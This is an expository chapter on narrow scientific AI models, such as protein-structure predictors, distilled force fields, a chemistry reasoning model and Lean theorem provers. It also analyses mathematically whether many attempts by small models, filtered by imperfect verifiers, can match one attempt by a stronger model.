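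## Narrow scientific models as tools and as researchers

A developer can get a cheap model by distilling a generalist or by specialization, which means training a model for only one scientific domain or task. Some specialists never had general ability because they take in only one type of data, such as the positions of atoms. Others start as general language models and lose much of their breadth in further training.

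### Labor or instrument

A specialist model supplies research labor if it chooses the next step of the work and interprets the result well enough to decide what should follow. If it answers one kind of query, and a researcher has to pose the query and interpret the answer, it is an instrument, like a microscope. Whether a model counts as labor or an instrument can depend on how much of the work is considered. For example, a theorem prover may choose every step in the proof of a theorem that somebody else chose.

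A developer can check whether a narrow scientific model supplies labor or is an instrument by imagining a thousand extra copies and no extra researchers. If the model supplies labor, more research gets done, though crowding will waste some of the effort. If it is an instrument, the extra copies add nothing once the existing researchers have answers to every query they can think of. The test for a winning population, q × r<sup>λ</sup> > 1, therefore makes sense only for models that supply labor.

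### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts it from the amino acid sequence. Jumper and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 2021. It has about 93 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the 100-billion-parameter language model in the earlier examples. The team trained a network on the public archive of structures determined in laboratories, used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, and then trained a new network on a mixture of the archive and the confident predictions.

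Training AlphaFold took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one GPU, not counting the initial search for related proteins. In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

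AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, and its accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 are available. It also does worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein. It gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, but a biologist has to pick the protein and decide what the shape implies, so AlphaFold is a tool rather than a researcher.

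### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate moving molecules by calculating the force on every atom, shifting each atom slightly, and repeating this a million times or more. Each step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take too long, so chemists train models called force fields to imitate them. The newest force fields cover a huge range of chemicals, which makes them slow, but most chemists study only a few materials at a time.

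Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, distilled these general models into small students, one for each kind of material. Like any force field, a student learns energies and forces from quantum calculations, but it also learns to match the teacher's energy Hessian, a table of how the force on each atom changes when any atom moves. A molecule of 100 atoms has 300 forces, three per atom, one in each direction, so its Hessian has 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries. The Hessian therefore gives the student much more to learn from each example, just as a small language model can learn more from its teacher's probabilities for every possible next token than from the single token that came next.

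Matching the whole table would be slow, so the student matches a few randomly chosen rows at each training step. Matching one row worked about as well as matching more, and training this way took 1.6 to 2 times as much compute as training without a teacher. With four rows, making a student took an average of 4 percent as much compute as making the teacher.

The table shows the average error in the forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, for two student designs, GemNet-dT with 0.67 million parameters and PaiNN with 1 million. The teacher has 15.8 million parameters for the yttrium materials and 4.7 million for the others.

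| Material | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error, no distillation | Student's error, distilled | Student's speed relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | GemNet-dT | 6.6 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 4.3× |
| Small molecules | PaiNN | 6.6 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 7.7× |
| Amino acids in water | GemNet-dT | 19.4 | 22.4 | 11.6 | 11.7× |
| Amino acids in water | PaiNN | 19.4 | 50.1 | 18.0 | 20.9× |
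| Iodine compounds | GemNet-dT | 15.3 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 10.0× |
| Iodine compounds | PaiNN | 15.3 | 51.2 | 23.7 | 18.3× |
| Yttrium materials | GemNet-dT | 45.2 | 32.5 | 21.3 | 2.8× |
| Yttrium materials | PaiNN | 45.2 | 55.5 | 25.7 | 8.1× |

Six of the eight distilled students were more accurate than their teachers, whereas none of the distilled language models were more accurate overall. Amin and colleagues suggest that the students did better because they can devote all their capacity to a narrow range of chemistry. Narrowness alone explains part of the result, since GemNet-dT beat the teacher on yttrium materials even without distillation. Parameter counts are a poor guide to r here, because PaiNN is both the larger and the faster student. The largest speedup was 48-fold, measured with each model at its best batch size.

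A student can also have a useful property that its teacher lacks. One teacher, with 220 million parameters, predicts forces directly because deriving them from the energy would have taken too much GPU memory. Its student, with 0.57 million parameters, derives them from the energy. In a long simulation of a 148-atom molecule, the total energy stayed constant with the student, as physics requires, but slowly drifted with the teacher.

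Amin and colleagues tested each student on new structures of the kind it was trained on, so their main results don't show how quickly accuracy falls on other kinds. A chemist who switches from iodine to yttrium would train another student. Amin and colleagues speculate that chemists may eventually use the general models almost only to produce specialists. With either kind of model, the chemist chooses the molecule and the temperature and works out what the motion means, so these models are instruments too.

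### A language model that reasons about chemistry

ether0 is harder to classify, because it is a language model that writes out its reasoning. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, made it at FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, from a general model with 24 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb it takes 4.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token, about a quarter of what a 100-billion-parameter model takes. It answers in SMILES, a notation that spells a molecule as a line of text, so that ethanol is CCO.

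The training set had 640,730 problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula, making a molecule more soluble, or finding a reaction that produces it from chemicals on sale. Training had four stages:

1. The base model imitated 14,021 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The team kept the wrong answers, because R1 got fewer than 1 percent right on many tasks and the aim was only to teach the form.
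2. Seven copies each practiced one group of tasks by reinforcement learning.
3. One model trained on 186,010 answers collected from the seven copies.
4. That model practiced all the tasks together, using 384 H100 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours.

The finished model beat every general and chemistry-specific language model in the comparison on every type of open-ended question. In one case it correctly worked out the structure of a plant compound, which o3, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 got wrong. It had apparently not learned the compound's name and used an invented one, "Quercetin-C", to keep track of it.

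ether0 predicted the products of reactions with 70 percent accuracy after training on 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer, an older specialist that isn't a language model, reached 64.1 percent after nearly 480,000. This comparison somewhat understates the data ether0 needed, because its base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including a good deal of chemistry.

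Narayanan and colleagues also report that training left ether0 unable to follow general instructions or hold a conversation over several turns. They don't expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry, such as proposing crystal structures. The base model could use tools, but ether0's training didn't include them. ether0 can reason to an answer, but it can't run a calculation, read the result and change course. In a research project it is still an instrument, although its base model could have supplied some labor.

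### Small theorem provers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) tuned two general models from the Qwen3 family, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to write Lean proofs, and compared them with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion. With 32 tries at each problem in MiniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 84.6 percent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4 percent. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 43 problems with 32 tries at each, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 86 when it had 184 tries and could fix errors that Lean reported.

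The students outperformed a model that had helped to teach them. Much of their early training data came from DeepSeek's provers, and they trained only on proofs that Lean had accepted, so they learned from the larger model's successes and not its failures. Later, when a student failed a problem, another language model wrote easier versions of it, and when a student solved a problem, that model wrote harder versions. The students kept learning from their own accepted proofs after they had nothing more to learn from the teacher.

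The 8-billion-parameter prover is 80 times smaller than DeepSeek's model but takes only about 4.6 times less compute per token, because DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter prover takes only slightly less compute per token than DeepSeek's model.

Provers have since become smaller still. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 86.1 percent of MiniF2F with 32 tries per problem. They started from about 800,000 proofs that Lean had accepted, many of them written by Goedel-Prover-V2, and used a language model to vary the statements. Their models then wrote proofs of the new statements, and they trained the models on those proofs without checking them first, though Lean accepted 87.8 percent of a sample of 2,000. They avoided a larger teacher at this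 stage because training the 4-billion-parameter model on a 32-billion-parameter model's output had been unstable.

Harder problems need far more tries. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with 32 tries per problem and 93 with 2,048. Each try averages about 18,700 tokens, so 2,048 tries at one problem take about 38 million tokens, or 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. That is two and a half times what the 200-billion-parameter research instance in the earlier example uses in a working day. Across the benchmark, most of the compute goes to problems the prover never solves.

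Theorem-proving models supply research labor within a single proof, where they choose the steps and, if they read Lean's error messages, also interpret results. In a mathematical project as a whole they are tools, because someone else decides what to prove and whether it matters.

The provers' accuracy also depends on how a problem is stated. Leang and colleagues reworded the MiniF2F problems and found that every prover lost accuracy, including their own, which had been trained on similar rewordings. Their 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.9 points and their 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.8, about as much as Goedel-Prover-V2.

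Real mathematical projects are a bigger change. Mathematicians working in Lean write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't yet proved. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected these gaps from 78 public projects and tested models on 1,000 of them. With 32 tries, the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 filled 11.3 percent and the general model Gemini Flash 3 filled 20.5 percent. Lean's automatic commands filled 8.4 percent. An agent built on Gemini Flash 3, which could search Lean's library and read error messages, filled 30.3 percent in at most 16 rounds. In one attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 laid out the steps of a proof and wrote "sorry" for each. Letson and colleagues note that the prover had trained on an older version of Lean and on whole theorems instead of gaps, so unfamiliar formats may explain some of the difference.

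### Where specialization pays

ether0's own results show fairly clearly when specialization works. Its open-ended tasks had between 19,000 and 116,000 training problems each, and software could check the answers, sometimes with the help of another predictive model. There it was well ahead of the general models. Its multiple-choice tasks, on properties such as toxicity and smell, had between 23 and about 5,700 problems each. On those it scored 50.1 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2. It passed o1 only when the question came with a worked example.

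Automatic checking helps because it lets developers use compute to produce training data. A prover can attempt a theorem eight times and learn from the attempts that Lean accepts, without a human-written proof. The method depends on the quality of the check. For example, some of ether0's early answers met the stated conditions with molecules that contained undesirable fragments. Without a check, developers need a large stock of correct answers. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory work, and chemists can produce more training data for a force field by running more quantum calculations.

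A problem that crosses domains usually lacks both a large set of solved examples and a quick way to check answers. Suppose a team wants a drug that blocks a certain protein, and AlphaFold's confidence is low where the drug should bind. A simulation would still run on the doubtful structure, and ether0 would still propose molecules, because neither takes AlphaFold's confidence as an input. Someone has to recognize that the next step should be a laboratory measurement. No archive holds thousands of such decisions with correct answers, and the team may wait years to learn whether its decision was right.

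### How an instrument changes the demand for labor

An instrument makes one step of a project cheap and leaves the others as they were. If the step takes a share p of the project's time and the instrument makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Take a project of 100 hours in which one step takes 60:

| Speedup of the step | Hours for the project | Speedup of the project | Share of time in the other steps |
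|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 2× | 70 | 1.43 | 57% |
| 5× | 52 | 1.92 | 77% |
| 20× | 43 | 2.33 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 40 | 2.5 | 100% |

If an instrument speeds up 60 hours of a 100-hour project, even an instantaneous one makes the project only 2.5 times faster. Doubling the instrument's speed from 20× to 40× raises the project's speedup from 2.33× to 2.41×. Keeping the instrument at 20× and halving the other 40 hours raises it to 4.35×.

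So a good instrument increases the demand for the labor it can't do. Without the instrument, a team with 10,000 hours finishes 100 projects and spends 4,000 hours on the other steps. With the 20× instrument, it finishes about 233 projects and spends about 9,300 hours on those steps. A large population of distilled generalists would be most useful for that work, if they could choose steps and interpret results well enough.

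The formula treats the 60 hours as working time. If a chemist does other work while a simulation runs, a faster force field shortens the wait but saves little labor. The formula also assumes that the project stays the same. A chemist with a fast force field may run twenty simulations instead of one and have twenty results to interpret. She may also attempt projects that were impossible before, in which case 2.5 underestimates the force field's value.

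### General models with tools

Some researchers doubt that specialized reasoning models are worth building. They cite the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Theorem proving has become a good test of this argument, and the relative performance of specialized and general models in that field changed within a year.

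*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard as of January. GPT-5, with one try and ten tool calls, had solved 28 problems, and Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86. Later that year, in *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put general models into a simple program, also called h1. The model edits a Lean file, receives the compiler's errors after each edit and can search Lean's library. When Lean rejects a finished proof, the model continues in a fresh context that includes a summary of the attempt, until it succeeds or runs out of money. The program includes no instructions for dividing up the proof.

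| System | Type of model | Solved, of 672 | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, January leaderboard | General | 28 | 1 try, 10 tool calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | Trained prover | 86 | 184 tries, with corrections |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion | Trained prover | 93 | 2,048 tries |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance | Trained prover | 581 | 10 days of H20 GPU time |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | General | 598 | \$1.08 on average |
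| GPT-5.5 in h1, with a few retries | General | 672 | \$17.86 on average |

The result for DeepSeek V4 Flash is the strongest evidence against small provers, because it is also a cheap model. If tokens from a 32-billion-parameter prover cost 10 cents per million, 2,048 tries would cost \$3.80 a problem. That is more than three times the cost of DeepSeek V4 Flash, for less than a sixth as many solutions. The gap also appears on FATE-X, a harder set of 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral exams or beyond. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90, while Leanstral 1.5, a trained prover, had a published score of 34.

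These comparisons aren't entirely fair to the specialists. Moalla and colleagues took most of the provers' results from publications, and the provers had fewer tools, which make a large difference. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 in h1 and 49 in h1 without its search and testing tools. In the agent from *A Minimal Agent*, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, the same model solved 18. A small prover with h1's tools might do much better than its published score, if its training left it able to use them.

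General models may also have seen some of the competition problems in training, and Moalla and colleagues say they can't measure this. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given the results on new problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, released before the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, solved all six of its problems at about \$8 each. In h1 it also settled eight of 236 statements listed as open research conjectures.

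Specialists can still add something when combined with a general model. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a general model with the trained prover AlphaProof, solved the open problem Erdős 125, on which sixteen attempts in h1 failed.

It is unclear whether ether0 is better for chemistry than current general models. FutureHouse compared it with general models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A chemist choosing between ether0 and a current general model would have to run the comparison again.

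General models are unlikely to replace AlphaFold or the force fields in the same way, because those models calculate numbers that would take far too many tokens to write out. The 148-atom molecule needs 444 force components at every step, and a nanosecond of simulation takes a million steps. At three tokens per component, that would be 1.3 billion tokens, even if a language model could get every number right. An instance that uses 2.5 million tokens a day would need about 530 working days. One of the distilled force fields simulates 2.4 nanoseconds of the same molecule in a day on a single GPU, so a general model would do better to call it as a tool.

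## Whether many attempts by a weak model equal one by a strong model

A small theorem prover often fails on its first try and succeeds on a later one, and the Lean proof checker identifies the proof that works. A developer might try to use cheap student models the same way on research problems, running ten attempts by a student for every attempt by the teacher and keeping whichever succeeds. This works only if the student produces a right answer at least occasionally and there is a way to tell it from the wrong ones.

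### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and earlier tries don't affect later ones. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. So

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a teacher model succeeds half the time, and a student model uses a tenth as much compute per attempt. If the student succeeds 10 percent of the time on every problem, ten attempts use the same compute as one teacher attempt and have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of at least one success. Seven attempts are enough to exceed the teacher's 50 percent.

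Now suppose the student succeeds 20 percent of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. Its average is still 10 percent, but ten attempts solve 89 percent of the first half and none of the second, which comes to 45 percent, and the student loses. More attempts would bring it closer to 50 percent but never past it. The retained share q, measured on single attempts, is 0.2 for both students. With r = 10 and λ = 1, the test for a winning population therefore gives 2 for both, even though their outcomes differ.

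Real problems probably vary more smoothly. The last column of the table is for a student whose chance of success is below about 5 percent on half of the problems and much higher on a few (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5). The figures are percentages of problems solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | 10% on every problem | 20% on half, 0 on the rest | Smooth spread, 10% on average |
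|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 50 | 80 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 50 | 93 |

With the smooth spread, each halving of the share of unsolved problems takes about four times as many attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty makes repeated attempts less successful than the formula predicts. The paper is a preprint, but this proof is short enough for a reader to check. Its headline claim, that thousands of attempts at one problem are worth about two independent ones, is about how precisely those attempts measure a model's average score on a benchmark. It does not limit the chance of solving the problem.

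In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured how much repeated attempts help on jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing code. They gave each model 32 attempts at every task in two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, solved 42 percent of TBLite tasks on a single attempt and 85 percent with 32 attempts. It would have solved practically all of them if it had a 42 percent chance on every task. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 21.6 percent on a single attempt and 56.2 percent with 32.

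That is still a large gain. The large open model GLM-5.2 solved 72.8 percent of TBLite in one attempt, so the small model would have scored higher if a perfect judge had picked from its 32 attempts. Tmax-9B, the same small model with further training for this kind of work, went from 55.1 percent on TBLite with one attempt to 84.0 percent with 32. On Terminal-Bench, its 32 attempts reached 61.8 percent, about level with the 62.3 percent GLM-5.2 scored in one attempt. But if an attempt by the large model costs ten times as much, a developer could afford only ten attempts by the small model for the same price.

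Extra attempts don't always favor the smaller model. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the gap between a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 671-billion-parameter one widened considerably as attempts at each MiniF2F problem rose from one to 8,192. Lean checked every proof, so the gap can't have widened because the small prover failed to recognize its correct proofs. The likely reason is that the small prover had a near-zero chance of success on more of the problems. A year later, a 4-billion-parameter model built by Leang and colleagues solved 89.8 percent of the same set with 2,048 attempts per problem, just above the 671-billion-parameter prover's 88.9 percent with 8,192. Most of that improvement came from better training. Going from 32 attempts to 2,048 used 64 times the compute and raised the small model's score by 3.7 percentage points.

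### Recognizing the right answer

A researcher who receives 32 attempts needs to know which one to use. Suvarna and colleagues had each of several models read the records of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at a task, score them one by one, and pick the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt was right, with GLM-5.2's own single attempt for comparison.

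| Who chooses among the 32 attempts | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| A perfect judge | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| One attempt by GLM-5.2 itself | 72.8 | 62.3 |

Even when the large model chose among 32 attempts by the small one, the result was worse than a single attempt by the large model. Tmax-9B's attempts are better than that small model's. The ranges Suvarna and colleagues report imply that GLM-5.2, choosing among 32 Tmax-9B attempts, would score between 70 and 77 percent on TBLite, about the same as its own single attempt, and between 47 and 54 percent on Terminal-Bench, well below its own single attempt.

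On one task, Qwen3.5-9B solved the problem once in 32 attempts, then scored 31 of the 32 as successes. GLM-5.2 picked out the right attempt every time. Qwen3.5-9B also overestimated its chances before starting. Its predicted success rate on TBLite was 38 points too high, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2, and it predicted an 88 percent chance of success on a Terminal-Bench task that it failed in all 32 attempts. A developer who wants students to pass hard problems up to a teacher could not rely on such a student to identify the hard ones.

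The choosers in this experiment only read the records. A chooser that could run its own tests on the result might do much better, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest trying this.

The first large studies of repeated attempts already showed a gap between producing a right answer and recognizing it. In 2024 Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 solutions to each problem from various models. The share of problems with at least one right solution kept rising throughout, while majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred solutions. The overtrained models of Roberts and colleagues, which looked so good with many attempts, also got credit if any attempt was right.

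Bay and Yearick reanalyzed public logs from that period to show why voting stalls. A vote returns the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make it win more reliably. In one log, a model with 1 billion parameters answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 percent of the problems and was the most common answer for 45 percent. The vote had settled by about 64 attempts. The model is tiny and dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current students, but the reason for the stall would apply to any model.

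Choosing also uses compute. *VeriHarness* (2026) put the cost of picking the best of ten attempts at long tasks at \$1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and \$3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, and several other methods cost more. This lowers r. If a student's attempt costs 1 unit, a teacher's attempt 10, and checking either one v, then the real cost ratio is

(10 + v) ÷ (1 + v)

If checking an attempt costs as much as a student's attempt, the ratio of the teacher's cost per attempt to the student's falls from 10 to 5.5. In the first example, the student gets five or six attempts for each of the teacher's and solves about 44 percent of the problems, fewer than the teacher solves. If checking costs as much as a teacher's attempt, the ratio falls to 1.8. Running a cheap student many times is therefore worthwhile only if checking is also cheap.

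### Wrong answers that pass

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Suppose the student succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and also 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are right and pass, and 9 of the 90 wrong ones pass too. So

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

where a is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Here that is 10 ÷ 19, about 53 percent. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Running more of them makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but whatever it accepts is still right only 53 percent of the time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a version of this result for an agent that retries until a check accepts its work.

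With this verifier, ten attempts at a problem lead to a correct accepted answer 46 percent of the time, an incorrect one 42 percent, and no accepted answer 12 percent. The student previously outscored the teacher by 65 percent to 50 but now falls behind. It would need 15 attempts to match the teacher, and if the verifier passed 12 percent of wrong answers instead of 10, no number of attempts would be enough.

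The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right, for models and verifiers of different quality.

| Model's success rate | Verifier passes 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, accepted answers are mostly right only if the verifier passes wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones. A student that succeeds once in a thousand tries therefore needs a far better verifier than its teacher does. Rejecting some right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the student can try again.

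*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on code. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests that run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are extended versions with many more tests. The paper used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. It sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

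Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers. If a weaker model's answers that pass the short tests are right less often than a stronger model's first attempts, no amount of compute will close the gap. This was true of several models in the study compared with GPT-4o.

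They then attached a penalty to each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with compute counted as free. Over the range of penalties they tried, the best number was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

More attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, even though by the formula that share stays constant for any single problem. Take the student that succeeds 20 percent of the time on half the problems and never on the others, with the verifier that passes a tenth of wrong answers. After one attempt per problem, 53 percent of accepted answers are right. This falls to 43 percent after ten attempts and 36 percent with unlimited attempts, because the problems still open are increasingly those the student can't solve,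 and the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to each. If a wrong accepted answer does as much harm as a right one does good, this student should stop after one attempt.

The models in the study, which include Llama 3.1, Code Llama and GPT-4o, are now old. For the Code Llama family and Cohere's Command models, wrong programs accumulated more slowly and the best number of attempts was higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The algebra doesn't depend on the models' age, but whether many attempts by a given weak model equal one by a given strong model has to be measured again.

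Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, ran much the same experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder models and got a more favorable result. The smaller models wrote eight programs per task, visible tests selected one, and hidden tests graded it. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Benchmark | 3 billion parameters, eight attempts | 7 billion, eight attempts | 32 billion, one attempt |
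|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5 | 89.4 | 85.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2 | 62.7 | 56.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the large one on every benchmark, though its lead on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem out of 175. It also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster and used less energy. These results don't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, whose condition applies only when the stronger model is far enough ahead.

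The speed comes partly from spare capacity. A chip generating only a few texts at once spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and extra attempts can use the parameters already fetched. This advantage disappears once the chip's arithmetic units are busy, as they would be in a data center running many research agents. Eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.75 times as many FLOP as one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model, if the programs are equally long.

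Galanti and colleagues also had the models write their own tests, as models would have to in most research. On BigCodeBench, the main problem was that these tests couldn't separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the models often produced no correct program, even after many attempts.

### Thinking longer instead of trying again

A weak model can also spend extra compute on one long attempt. Ruiloba Portilla looked at how far this goes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), a post written during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grouped published benchmark runs by the training compute of the model and compared the tokens that the best models in each group used. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP reached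 a score of 70 percent with 111,300 tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The post calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its own token counts give 14.)

However, a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times the tokens would take roughly 4.5 times the inference compute. That puts c near 0.65 in the tradeoff between training and running a model, toward the low end of the range implied by Villalobos and Atkinson's techniques. The calculation is rough because developers rarely follow the rule now and the two groups of models differ in more than compute.

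Ruiloba Portilla found that beyond some number of tokens, extra thinking stopped helping in every period he examined. The benefit also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much with each extra token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison covers only two models at three effort settings each, but the overall pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to do research with small models.

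### Open problems on an equal budget

The best test of strong against weaker models on real research comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reported a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were all unsolved in August. Bloom, who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with \$300 of compute, 72 hours and no human help.

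A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the same money buys about twice as many tokens from Sol.

A difference of two out of 68 against none could easily be luck. The repeated attempts are more convincing evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom reran Astra on many of the conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent.

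| Conjecture | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | \$617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

On conjectures 74 and 126, Astra succeeded ten times out of ten, each time for less than \$300, while the other four models failed all eight of their attempts. This is a real difference in ability, and a few more attempts by the weaker models probably would not have closed it.

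The results also show that some research problems are much harder than others. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, about 7 percent. If it had that chance on every conjecture, about three attempts at each would have solved about a dozen of the 61, but it solved five. Extra attempts found three more solutions, but all the attempts cost over \$220,000 in total, compared with about \$20,000 for the benchmark run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

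A stronger model could solve more of the problems. By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, credits many of those solutions to OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

The budgets were not quite equal. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the program charged its usage at Sol's prices, and attempts that ran out of money had actually cost \$545 to \$572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost under \$300 at the true prices, which removed a disproof of conjecture 1 from the official score. But Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display. The weaker models were also large commercial systems making one long attempt each, so the run is only indirect evidence about distilled models making hundreds of short attempts.

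### Research with a near-perfect verifier

Verifiers in formal mathematics come closest to never accepting a wrong answer. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a proof checker designed to withstand cheating. It compiles the submission in isolation, requires the theorem to be identical to the trusted statement, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. Epoch AI expects wrong proofs to pass only extremely rarely.

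The formal statement can still be wrong, because a person or a model has to translate the conjecture into Lean, and a mistranslated conjecture may be much easier to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes this risk as fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, which involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. The risk is higher when a statement depends on long chains of definitions.

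Lean also rejects correct ideas that nobody has formalized, and formalizing them can take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. A student model that has the right idea but can't finish formalizing it gets no credit.

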